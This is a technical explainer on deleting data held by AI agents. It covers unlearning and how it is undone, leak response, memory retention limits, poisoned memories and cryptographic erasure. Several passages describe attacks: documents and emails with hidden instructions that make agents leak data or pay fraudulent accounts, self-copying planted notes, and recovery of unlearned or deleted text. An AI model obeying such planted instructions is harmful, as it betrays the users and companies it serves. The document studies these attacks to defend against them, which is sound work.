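Developers can try to remove such material by "unlearning", which usually means training the model further to steer it away from chosen texts while trying to preserve its other abilities. Evidence suggests that many methods stop the model from producing the material without removing it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested several methods on a model that had learned a set of news articles. They gave the model the beginning of an article and scored how closely it could reproduce the rest. The score was 56.3 out of 100 before unlearning, and a widely used method called NPO reduced it to 0.3. The researchers then trained the model for 75 steps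 on a small part of the targeted material, and the score rose to 41.5.

They also trained small decoders to extract answers from the model's inner layers. In one example, they asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. After unlearning, the model's own answer was wrong (2004), but a decoder attached to one of its later layers produced the correct year, 2005.

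The score of 41.5 probably overstates what survived, because the model may have learned some of the material from the retraining itself. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the removed data and checking which model recovers faster. Reisizadeh and colleagues' results table does not include this comparison. Their decoder results are stronger evidence, because they tested the decoders on questions held out of the decoders' training.

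Other ways of recovering the material don't require retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work that sampled answers at random from models' probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely answer, and retrieved most of what the models had supposedly unlearned. Compressing a model can also bring material back, even when an operator does it only to run the model on cheaper hardware and no attacker is involved.

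Newer methods do better. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, held the news score to 26.8 after retraining, still nearly half the original. On a second test, about invented authors, it matched NPO. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall of news articles at 5.8 after compression, up from 1.1 before, and recall of books below 1. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that resisted retraining better than the older methods it was compared with, but not as well as a model retrained without the data.

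A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), places most methods that adjust weights in this way at its weakest level, where the model stops producing the material under normal prompting but may still contain it. It is also hard to verify that a method has done more than this. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note that the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the data, which is too expensive in practice. That model would play the role of Garg and colleagues' ideal world, in which nobody supplied the data. Peleg and colleagues looked instead for signs in the unlearned model's internal activity. Their measures correlated with how easily attacks recovered unlearned material, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack, so a good score does not prove that the material is gone.

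One approach, differential privacy, is applied during training, before any deletion request, and limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. Garg et al. and Cohen et al. both show that it can satisfy their definitions without changes to the model after a request. However, the protection weakens as the amount of data to delete grows, and one supplier's terms might appear in hundreds of purchasing records.

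The manufacturer should therefore not rely on unlearning. It should require employees to use business accounts whose terms exclude training, and keep contracts out of its own fine-tuning data. If a contract gets into that data, the company can discard the fine-tuned model and repeat the fine-tuning without the contract, starting from the original model, which was not trained on it. That is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch.

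### After a leak: the password, the file and the discount

Suppose the agent posts the database password to an outside address at 10 a.m. on Monday and also tells the rival supplier about the discount, and someone discovers both at 2 p.m.

The password is the easier problem because it can be revoked. Once the database administrator changes it, the copies in the attacker's files, the agent's memory and 35 days of backups become useless without anyone having to find them. The administrator should also close any open sessions and look for accounts the attacker may have created. Changing the password doesn't recover anything the attacker read from the database between 10 and 2, so the manufacturer has to work out what that was, which depends on having kept the right logs.

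Giving the agent a credential that expires automatically after, say, 15 minutes would have been even better. This achieves what Vanish attempted, because the database enforces the expiry and every copy of the credential stops working, wherever it is. An automated attack could still use the credential within those 15 minutes, so the credential's permissions should also be narrow.

Sharing a file can be only partly undone. If the agent sent the rival a link to the comparison spreadsheet, the manufacturer can withdraw access, which stops anyone who hasn't opened the file from doing so. If someone has downloaded the file, or the agent sent it as an attachment, the manufacturer can only ask the recipient to delete it. Agents should therefore share links that require the recipient to sign in, which also gives the manufacturer a record of who opened the file.

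The discount can't be made secret again. The supplier could offer a different rate next year, but the rival would still know that this customer had been paying 18% less than list price. The manufacturer can ask the rival in writing to delete the email and not to use the figure. A reputable company may well agree, particularly if it wants the manufacturer's business, but the manufacturer would have to trust it to comply.

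The supplier can still limit the harm if it learns soon that a competitor has its price, because it can prepare before the competitor makes an offer or other customers start asking for the same discount. The manufacturer should tell the supplier what information was sent, when and to whom. The price will also lose value over time, since it will be out of date once the contract is renewed at a new rate.

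The contract probably names the supplier's account manager and gives their phone number, and this personal data brings legal duties too. Garg and colleagues note that under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that has made personal data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. This would not cover the discount, which is a commercial secret. The duty to tell the supplier that the discount had been disclosed would normally come from the contract's confidentiality clause.

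All of these steps depend on knowing where the information went. Garg and colleagues observe that a company can hardly delete data properly unless it tracks how it uses that data. For outgoing messages, a list of recipients, file names and times may be enough to begin with, and it needn't include the contract's text.

### What the agent may read and send

Since the discount can't be revoked, the manufacturer has to protect it before the agent starts work. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity, presenting a series of attacks in August 2025, distinguished between "soft boundaries" and "hard boundaries". Soft boundaries are instructions, training and filters that make a model less likely to misbehave. Hard boundaries are technical restrictions that make an action impossible. An instruction never to reveal the discount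 is a soft boundary, while removing the agent's ability to email outside companies is a hard one, although it makes the agent less useful.

The hard boundary is easy to set up for both the technical annex and the password. The agent doesn't need the annex to compare prices, so the manufacturer can store it separately and deny the agent access. If the agent needs something from the database, the software around the model can log in and return only the result, so the password never enters the context window. Credentials are an obvious target, and one of Zenity's demonstrations extracted them from a developer's own files. Freestone also recommends keeping credentials away from the model and checking each request for data against the permissions of the person the agent is working for.

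Those permissions don't protect the discount, because the buyer and the agent are both allowed to read the contract. The manufacturer has to restrict sending instead. It could divide the job between two agents. The first reads the contract and drafts the order, but cannot contact anyone outside the company. The second asks rival suppliers for their best price on 500 units without ever seeing the contract, so it can't reveal the discount. The manufacturer may pay slightly more because it can't give rivals a price to beat.

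Someone should approve any outgoing message that draws on a confidential document. The buyer would probably have stopped the email about "our current 18%". A list of approved recipients would be a weaker protection because the manufacturer sometimes buys from the rival, so the rival might well be on the list. A list of approved websites has a similar weakness, since EchoLeak's data left through a Microsoft service that the security rules allowed.

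The manufacturer should also control what can influence the first agent. Sharbat recommends specifying exactly who can trigger an agent by email, which in this case could be just the buyer. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents, which is awkward for a purchasing agent that has to compare another company's quote with an internal contract. One solution is to have a separate model call, with no tools or access to the contract, read the quote and enter the price, quantity and delivery date in a form. The software can reject any entry that isn't a number or a date before passing the form to the agent, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

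## Choosing how long to keep agent memory

So far, we have assumed that the manufacturer limits agent memory to seven days. Raising the limit to thirty days would let the purchasing agent remember more, while lowering it to one day would leave less for a thief to steal. The value of a shorter limit depends largely on how long an intruder would go unnoticed.

### How many records a thief could take

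Suppose an agent saves *r* records a day and its software deletes each one after *T* days. After the first *T* days, the agent's memory holds about *rT* records at any time, and someone who copies it once gets all of them.

If the purchasing agent reads 20 contracts a day and saves ten notes about each, *r* is 200. Under a one-year limit the store holds 73,000 records. Cutting the limit to 30 days reduces that to 6,000.

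An intruder gets more records the longer they stay. They find the last *T* days of records on arrival, then copy each new record as the agent saves it. After *D* days they have about *r(T + D)* records, including any that have since expired from the store. An intruder who stays for 20 days gets 10,000 records under a 30-day limit and 4,200 under a one-day limit. No limit can bring the total below 4,000, because the agent saves that many records during those 20 days.

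The manufacturer protects 200 records for each day it cuts from either *T* or *D*. Catching intruders ten days sooner therefore protects as many records as shortening the limit by ten days, and the agent doesn't have to delete anything earlier.

*T* should be how long records actually last. With the backups described earlier, a note with a seven-day limit can survive for 43 days, so an intruder who can reach the backups could take 8,600 records at once instead of 1,400.

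### How long intruders go unnoticed

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by the security firm Mandiant. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers inside companies. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hides on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

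IBM's figures are much higher. Companies took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. IBM surveyed 602 organizations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, as Alston Privacy notes. A few very long breaches raise a mean much more than a median, and the two companies studied different incidents. IBM's total of 247 days is also not quite the same as *D*, because a thief may take everything in an afternoon and leave months before anyone notices. But an intruder who is still inside can keep copying until the company shuts them out, so the 64 days of containment can also count toward *D*.

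The table below applies the formula to an agent that saves 200 records a day, using Mandiant's figures and rounding the longest stay to 400 days.

| Retention limit | One-time theft | Intruder stays 14 days | 122 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 73,000 | 75,800 | 97,400 | 153,000 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 8,800 | 30,400 | 86,000 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 4,200 | 25,800 | 81,400 |
| 1 day | 200 | 3,000 | 24,600 | 80,200 |

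Cutting retention from a year to 30 days reduces the number of exposed records in every column, by 88% if the intruder stays for two weeks and by 44% if they stay for 400 days. Cutting it from seven days to one removes 1,200 records in every column, which is 29% of the total for a two-week intruder but less than 5% for one who stays 122 days. A company that mainly fears spies will gain little from a one-day limit and should put the effort into detection. Detection depends on security logs, which Kutscher recommends keeping for well over 90 days, so the manufacturer shouldn't apply its memory limit to them.

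### Leaks of stored conversations

A test of McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, closely resembles the one-time theft in the model. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall used its own AI agent to attack Lilli. Within two hours the agent could read a database of 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, reported the flaw by email, and McKinsey closed the unprotected access points the next day. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that client data was compromised.

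McKinsey introduced Lilli across the firm in July 2023 and reported more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt got one reply, that rate would produce about 32 million messages in 32 months, roughly two-thirds of the number CodeWall counted. The estimate is rough, but CodeWall's higher count suggests McKinsey was deleting few old messages, if any. CodeWall did not give the date of the oldest message.

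If the messages went back to the launch, they averaged about 1.5 million a month, so a 30-day limit would have left about that many for the agent to find, 97% fewer than without the limit. The real number would probably have been higher because use of Lilli was growing. The limit also wouldn't have covered the 3.68 million passages of McKinsey's research in the same system, which the firm keeps on purpose.

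Consumer apps have left similar archives open. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, including complete chat histories. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the AI service 302.ai had exposed more than 144,000 chat logs, although nobody had confirmed malicious access.

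A retention limit deletes nothing from a store that is younger than the limit. In late January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found an open database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with more than a million log entries. According to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*, the entries began on January 6, so a 30-day limit would not yet have deleted any of them.

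The leak at Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, is a better test of *r(T + D)* because the company already kept its logs for only a short time. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that an unprotected database held only two to seven days of logs, including 116 gigabytes of user logs. Search engines that list exposed devices had indexed the database in mid-February 2025. Researchers found it on April 22, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*, so it had been open for at least about 66 days.

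Someone who visited once could have taken at most a week of logs, while someone who came back every other day from mid-February could have collected 68 to 73 days' worth, or 10 to 34 times as much. Neither account reports that anyone did this. The logs also contained login tokens that a thief could have used to log in as users and read their older chats, which the short limit on the logs did not protect.

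Intruders can also steal prompts without accessing a store. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing bait credentials to AI services and watched for anyone using the credentials. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the team found breaches at three providers and cases where zero data retention settings had been ignored. None of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*.

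If an intruder reads requests as they arrive, the exposure is still *rD* even when the provider deletes each request immediately after answering it (*T* = 0). At 200 requests a day (*r*), three months of unnoticed access (*D*) would expose about 18,000 requests.

### When one record matters more than thousands

In the model, every record counts equally, but the thieves in these cases didn't treat them that way. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that within hours, thieves were testing Amazon cloud keys stolen from the Dragos prompts. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers from which someone stole 53 sets of bait cloud credentials over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. The thief's script searched by name for the settings files of several AI coding tools.

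For a single important record, the useful question is how likely a thief is to get it. Suppose break-ins begin at random, on average once every 1,000 days, and each lasts 20 days. An intruder gets the record if a break-in starts at any point from 20 days before the agent saves it until the software deletes it. That window is *T + D* days long, and the probability of at least one break-in starting in it is

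1 − e^(−(*T* + *D*)/1000)

This comes to 32% with a one-year limit, 5% with a 30-day limit and 2% with a one-day limit. The break-in rate is invented, but as before, most of the gain comes from getting rid of very long lifetimes.

A 2% risk may be acceptable for the supplier's discount, but it is too high for the database password because the manufacturer can eliminate that risk by keeping the password out of memory.

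The calculation also assumes that the agent records the secret only once. If the agent opens the same contract every Monday, it writes a new note about the discount just as last week's note expires, so there is always a note to steal. A retention limit therefore does much less to protect information the agent keeps going back to than information it has finished with.

### When the retention period starts

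Under **fixed expiry**, the software deletes each record a set time after saving it, no matter how often the agent uses it. This limit is easy to explain to a supplier and to check. However, it deletes useful notes along with useless ones, and the agent then has to look the information up again.

**Sliding expiry** restarts the retention period at each use or update, which keeps whatever the agent still needs. Infosys' *Time-To-Live (TTL) Implementation* describes an agent platform where a job runs at 3 a.m. each day and removes the checkpoints and long-term history of any conversation inactive for 30 days. The removed records then stay in a recycle bin for 15 days, during which they can be restored.

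Suppose the buyer keeps one long conversation for each supplier and returns to it every four weeks. No gap reaches 30 days, so a password she pasted into the first message will stay there for as long as the manufacturer buys from that supplier. Any new message in the conversation restarts the 30-day period, even if nobody uses the password again.

Irregular use has much the same effect. If the agent uses an item at random times, *u* times a day on average, the item lasts an average of (e^(*uT*) − 1)/*u* days before it has gone *T* days unused. With a 30-day sliding limit, an item used about once a week lasts about 500 days, and one used about every three days lasts about 180 years.

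How long a memory lasts also depends on what counts as use. *FSFM*, the proposal for selective forgetting, measures a memory's decay from its last access. If software counts every retrieval as an access, a note can be kept just because it appears in search results, even if the model ignores it. *FSFM* partly addresses this by deleting security-critical content without waiting for it to decay.

The simplest remedy is to add a maximum age to sliding expiry. The software deletes a record 30 days after its last use or 90 days after saving it, whichever comes first. The agent can keep a record it uses regularly for up to three months, and the manufacturer can still give its supplier a date by which the record will be gone.

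With **task-end expiry**, the software deletes a task's working notes when the task ends. *T* in the model is then the average task length. If purchasing tasks take half a day on average, the store holds only about 100 records, fewer than under a one-day limit. However, notes are never deleted if a task never ends because the software crashed or the buyer forgot about the order. If 5% of the records belong to abandoned tasks, ten a day will accumulate, or 3,650 after a year. Task-end expiry therefore needs a maximum age too, although one that is too short will disrupt orders still waiting for a signature.

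### Separate limits for different kinds of record

The manufacturer can set different retention periods for different kinds of record. *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, an unsigned opinion piece, suggests minutes to hours for the state of a task, days to weeks for observations about how work went, and longer for user preferences. It also suggests short lifetimes for facts from outside systems until they are rechecked. The piece has no data to support these periods, but it is sensible to keep each kind of record only as long as the agent is likely to need it.

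It also proposes that a memory should become long-lasting only after repeated confirmation, for example if the agent has observed the same fact in several runs. That is a good test of whether a fact is true, but not of whether it is safe to keep. A database password that works every morning would pass easily. The manufacturer needs to sort records by sensitivity as well as by reliability, perhaps like this:

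| Kind of record | Retention period starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and API keys | Never saved | None needed |
| Progress on an open order | When the order closes | Immediate deletion, plus a maximum age |
| Prices and contract terms | When the agent saves the note | 7 days |
| Unconfirmed claims from outsiders | When the agent saves the note | 1 day |
| Delivery and formatting preferences | When the agent saves the note | 1 year |

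Suppose that of the 200 records the agent would save each day, two contain credentials, 38 contain contract terms and 160 contain harmless preferences. Under a single 30-day limit, an intruder who stays for 20 days gets 10,000 records, including 2,000 sensitive ones that could hurt the supplier. The separate limits raise the total sixfold, to about 62,600, but cut the number of sensitive records by almost half, to 1,026. A company that counted only total records would wrongly conclude that the separate limits were worse.

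These figures depend on the software sorting each record correctly. It might mistake a note such as "use the blue folder, login is in line 3" for a preference. Anything the software can't classify should get a short limit.

### False memories planted by attackers

Deleting old memories also limits how long a false or malicious memory that an attacker has planted in an agent can influence the agent's work.

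The manufacturer pays the supplier every Friday. Suppose someone posing as the supplier emails the manufacturer to say that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent saves this as a fact. The agent could direct 52 payments to the wrong account if it keeps the note for a year, four or five if it keeps it for 30 days, and one if it keeps it for seven days.

An attack can also lie dormant. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant. Nothing happens until days later, when a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives all updates to the user's schedule. If the software had deleted the earlier session by then, the message would have had nothing to trigger. Microsoft based the example on cases that security researchers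 had reported to it.

Planted memories don't reliably lose their effect as other records accumulate. *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, mixed planted memories with up to 500 other records in two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. The extra records diluted the planted ones, but the overall corruption rate was still 39% to 44% at 500 records. Changing how the software searched the memory reduced the rate to about 21%.

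Another paper with the same short name, *MemPoison* (2026), describes an attack designed to survive normal memory upkeep. After planting a memory, the researchers ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the software merged, updated or forgot old entries. The attack's success rate stayed high in each case. The planted memory survived forgetting partly because an attacker can present it as important, which makes the software more likely to keep it.

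A good argument for fixed expiry is that an attacker who writes the text of a memory can't use that text to change the date the software saved it, provided the model can't edit the date. The attacker can, however, make the memory look important or relevant, and can get the agent to use it often enough to renew a sliding limit.

A short retention limit may not prevent harm, because an attacker may need only one session. A single payment to the wrong account could be a serious loss, and the agent might make it on the day it saves the note. In the ZombieAgent attack described earlier, the planted instructions leaked data every time the user wrote to ChatGPT, so even a one-day limit would have left time for harm. The manufacturer should have someone phone the supplier, on a number it already has, before anyone pays a new account, and rely on expiry only to limit the damage if that check fails.

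The agent may also write the memory again. *MemoryDojo* (2026), another set of tests, distinguishes persistence from propagation. Persistence means that the agent retrieves the original planted entry, while propagation means that later sessions create new entries containing the planted material or add it to harmless existing ones. For example, an agent that has acted on a false memory may save a note about what it did. Fixed expiry limits persistence but not propagation, because each new entry gets its own retention period.

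A shorter limit can still stop the spread if copying is rare. Suppose the agent retrieves each copy of the false bank details once a day and, 5% of the time, writes a new note that repeats them. With a 30-day limit, each copy produces an average of 1.5 more, so the false details can survive indefinitely. A seven-day limit reduces that average to 0.35, so the details eventually disappear, as they would with any limit below 20 days in this example.

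An attacker can defeat a short retention limit by adding an instruction to save the note again whenever the agent reads it. Each copy then produces another every day, so even a two-day limit is too long. The manufacturer could prevent this by giving each new note the expiry date of the note it came from, but its software would first have to track which memories came from which.

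## Expiring summaries, embeddings and other derived copies

Agent software routinely creates derived memories, which are new records made from something the agent has already read. A note that copies itself into new notes is an extreme case. More often, the software condenses long conversations into summaries, extracts facts from them, or converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a search find passages with similar meanings. If the manufacturer deletes its contract notes on schedule but keeps the memories derived from them, the 18% discount stays in the memory store.

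### How summarizing restarts the retention period

Suppose each item expires 30 days after the software saves it. The agent saves a note about the discount on day 0, and on day 29 it writes a monthly summary that repeats the figure. The note expires on day 30, but the summary is a new item with its own 30 days, so it lasts until day 59. If the agent includes the figure in another summary on day 58, the figure lasts until day 88. After *k* such rewrites, it has lasted 30 + 29*k* days. Twelve rewrites keep it for more than a year, but an auditor checking the store on any day would find nothing more than 30 days old.

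Some commercial products restart the period this way. Google's Memory Bank, which stores memories for agents, can merge new information into an existing memory. Google Cloud's *Configuration for TTL of the memories in the Memory Bank* states that the memory then expires one full TTL after the update. If the buyer mentions the supplier's new delivery address on day 29 and the software adds it to the note about the discount, the whole note lasts until day 59.

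Amazon's AgentCore Memory has a different gap. It stores messages and tool calls as short-term "events", and a background process turns these into long-term records such as facts, preferences and summaries. According to AWS's *class Memory (construct)*, the expiry setting, 90 days by default, covers only the raw events, so shortening it to 30 days does not limit how long the extracted facts are kept. AWS's *How it works* shows that the default extraction instructions require the model to include specific numbers and preserve them when it merges records. This makes the memory more useful, but it can also preserve the specific number that the supplier wants deleted.

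### Inherited expiry

The repair is to make every derived item expire no later than whichever of its sources expires first. If the software writes item *d* at time *t* with its own limit *T*, using sources *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

expiry(*d*) = min(*t* + *T*, expiry(*p*₁), …, expiry(*p*ₘ))

The summary from day 29 now expires on day 30, with the note. Any summary of that summary also expires then, because the rule applies again at each step. The same rule keeps a planted note from outlasting its original expiry date through instructions to save it again at every reading, as long as the model can't edit the date.

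A "source" here should mean an occasion on which the agent read something, and the retention period should start then. A contract, for example, may stay in the document system for ten years, so its deletion date doesn't help decide when the agent's notes on it should expire. If the agent opens the contract again the next Monday, the notes from that second reading get a later expiry date.

This rule affects rolling summaries most. If the agent combines its previous summary with the week's new notes every seventh day, the summaries from days 7, 14, 21 and 28 all derive from notes saved on day 0, so they all expire on day 30. The last one lasts only two days, even though it covers notes saved on day 27. Each note remains until its own expiry date, but about once a month the agent loses its whole overview.

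Mixing records with different retention limits also means the whole summary must expire at the shortest limit. If a summary of delivery preferences and contract terms includes one unconfirmed claim from an outsider, the claim's one-day limit applies to the entire summary.

The manufacturer can avoid most of this by having the agent write a separate daily summary for each kind of record and never merge the summaries. With a 30-day limit, each summary lasts about 29 days, and the agent can read the latest 30 when it needs an overview. An employee could also approve keeping something plainly harmless for longer, such as the fact that the supplier delivers on Tuesdays. Summaries needed to resume a paused order are harder to deal with.

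### Recording where each memory came from

To apply inherited expiry, the software needs lineage, a record of which earlier items each derived memory came from. It can't easily reconstruct that record later by searching for the secret. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. The chatbot's context contains only the last five messages, so the one about Paris soon drops out. But the chatbot has already written a reply that reveals the location, and that reply is still in its context when the user asks another question, so the next answer reveals the location again. Simply dropping old messages from an agent's context would fail in the same way.

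Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM uses these records to remove every reply that depended on it, then every reply that depended on those. DeLLM normally gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. If every reply also had the previous exchange in its context, as most chatbots' replies do, deleting one message would require deleting everything after it.

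In one test, 100 invented people each shared ten facts with an assistant and then asked it to forget one. Models with the full conversation in their context still answered 96% to 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly. DeLLM answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models with no memory, and it still answered questions about the remaining facts.

Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message whose embedding was similar enough to the request. To match DeLLM's deletion rate on 20 of the invented people, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the facts that should have been kept fell from 100% to 25.8%.

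DeLLM doesn't record links between a user's own messages. If the user mentions living in Paris and later mentions running beside the Seine, deleting the first message doesn't delete the second. Ohrimenko also accepts soft deletion, which wouldn't stop an intruder who copies the database from reading the deleted data.

Few agent memory systems record lineage, the links between source data and the copies derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that research on deletion has focused on removing data from model weights. *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for agent memory, proposes extending these links to caches. Its example is a support agent that replaces an outdated refund policy but keeps a summary and cached data based on the old one.

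### Text left behind by ordinary deletion

Even when the software knows which memories to remove, its delete command may leave the text on disk. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory layer, offers both expiry dates and deletion. The expiry dates only hide a memory from searches, so they are not a retention limit. Dutt (2026) writes in *What Is Memory Staleness in AI?*, a post on Mem0's own site, that "Expiry changes visibility, not existence." According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, anyone who requests an expired memory by its ID still gets it, and clearing the date makes it searchable again.

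Deletion in Mem0 goes further, and Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* presents it as a way to satisfy erasure requests under privacy law. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested deletion in version 2.2.1, the newest listed in the late-November copy of Mem0's release notes. They sent Mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for the memories about those secrets and deleted all three matches. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files. Mem0 had copied the deleted text into a history table, and the database file behind its search index still contained the text too. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history table after deletion.

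These tests used the open-source version with its default storage, so Mem0's hosted service may behave differently. A company running the open-source version should clear the history table on the same schedule as the memories. It should also check what an old memory replaced, because Dutt explains that deleting a memory leaves the outdated version in place by default, and that version can then reappear in searches. For example, if a note about an 18% discount replaced one about last year's 15% discount, deleting the newer note could bring the 15% figure back.

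Google's Memory Bank also keeps a history. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a preview feature that saves a snapshot at every change and lets operators restore a deleted memory within 48 hours. This helps operators undo mistakes, but it keeps the memory for at least two days after deletion.

### Recovering text from deleted embeddings

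Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) showed in *Ghost Vectors* that a deleted embedding, though only a list of several hundred numbers, can reveal part of the original text.

The researchers studied a common type of search index in which each embedding is linked to its neighbors and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so databases usually mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in each of three systems and tried to delete 500. They could still read all 500 deleted embeddings directly from ChromaDB's index file. The index they used in FAISS had no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there.

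The researchers turned embeddings back into text with Vec2Text, a model that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target and revises the guess to bring the two closer. From 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies, it recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. From 1,000 synthetic patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. The Wikipedia results are therefore closer to a favorable case for the attacker, because the model had been trained on similar writing.

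A random database password would probably be as hard to recover as a medical record number. The discount is easier to guess, because there are only a few dozen plausible rates. An intruder could write the sentence "the supplier gives us an *N*% discount" for each rate, compute the embeddings and see which is closest to the deleted embedding. Ameur and colleagues tried a similar attack on 35 secrets after ordinary deletion, and for 26 of them they could pick the true sentence from 100 candidates. Their candidates differed in both a number and an invented name, so telling 18% from 17% might be harder.

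### Linera: one deletion for a whole family of memories

Cryptographic erasure deals with leftover copies by encrypting each item and later destroying its key, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including any in backups. But if each item has its own key, destroying the key to the contract note leaves a summary of the note readable. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, makes the summary's key depend on the note's.

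Linera first needs a record of each memory's lineage. When a model writes a memory, Linera records everything in the model's context at that moment as the memory's parents, whether or not the model seems to have used it. The researchers prove that, if the original sources are independent of one another, a memory not recorded as a source's descendant cannot depend on that source's contents.

A function, *F*, computes each item's key from a single secret, *S*, and the item's random tag. The function works like a tree with 32 levels. Each branching point has a random-looking number called a seed, and anyone who has a seed can compute the two below it but not the one above. The item keys are at the bottom. To forget one item, Linera deletes the top seed and every seed on the path down to that item, keeping only those that branch off the path. The remaining seeds, 32 at most, can still produce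 every key except the forgotten one. Cryptographers call this puncturing.

For a derived memory *d* with parents *p*₁ to *p*ₘ and tag *t*, the key is

*k*(*d*) = KDF(*k*(*p*₁), …, *k*(*p*ₘ), *F*(*S*, *t*))

where KDF is a standard function that mixes its inputs irreversibly into a new key. To decrypt the monthly summary, the software needs the key to the contract note, and for that it needs the key to the agent's reading of the contract. One puncture at the reading makes both unreadable, and the software doesn't have to find them first. The last input gives each derived memory a puncture point of its own, so an operator can also delete a mistaken summary without affecting the contract note.

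Linera also encrypts embeddings, in batches, with a batch key that depends on the key of every item in the batch. When an item must be deleted, the software decrypts the batch, makes the puncture and saves a new batch without that item or its descendants. Old copies of the batch can no longer be decrypted.

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on ten very long conversations, with 5,953 turns in 272 sessions, from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory. They inserted 71 turns containing secrets, such as an apartment door code. For each session, a language model read the new turns and three similar earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. The researchers then deleted the 71 turns and gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys.

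| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary row deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| One key for each group of five sessions | 67 |
| Linera | 0 |

The researchers counted a secret as recovered even if the attacker found only its topic or identified it from an embedding. But for 60 of the 67, the attacker could read the exact secret in a memory the model had written, so the loose definition matters little here.

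The other methods in the table deleted only the original turn. A system that recorded the same lineage but destroyed a separate key for each descendant would probably also have scored zero. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from recording lineage. The linked keys also protect against a bug or crash that would otherwise leave a descendant behind.

Recording less lineage was unsafe. When the researchers recorded only the three items with the closest embeddings as the new memory's parents, the attacker learned the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets.

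Ameur and colleagues state three limits that no storage system can overcome:

- The model's weights may already contain the information.
- Another source may repeat it. If the buyer pastes the password into two messages, forgetting one leaves the other. *MemCut* (2026) shows that ordinary surviving records can also be enough to infer a secret.
- Someone may have copied the information out of the system before the deletion, as when the agent emailed the rival supplier.

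Linera also leaves the lineage itself unencrypted, so an intruder can see that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it.

### How many memories one deletion destroys

Linera erases every memory that was written with the forgotten item in the writer's input, including many that never mention the item. When the researchers connected Linera to Mem0 and had Linera forget the two messages containing secrets, only one of the 11 memories survived, because Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts.

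The size of this loss follows a simple rule. Suppose a memory depends on *f* original sources, and users ask the system to forget a random share *p* of all sources. Each source survives with probability 1 − *p*, and the memory survives only if all of its sources do, so its chance of surviving is

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 1%, a memory that depends on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving. Session-level memories in the LoCoMo test depended on an average of 181.5 turns, and a memory with that many sources has a 16% chance. Some memories, such as those from early in a conversation, had far fewer sources. Taking this into account, the formula predicted that forgetting 1% of turns would erase 77.2% of the session-level memories. The measured share was 73.0%.

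A session had only about 22 turns, so most of the 181.5 turns came from the three earlier memories that the model read each time, which were themselves derived from earlier turns. The researchers then had the model extract facts from four turns at a time without reading earlier memories. Forgetting 1% of turns now erased 3.8% of the memories, as the formula had predicted.

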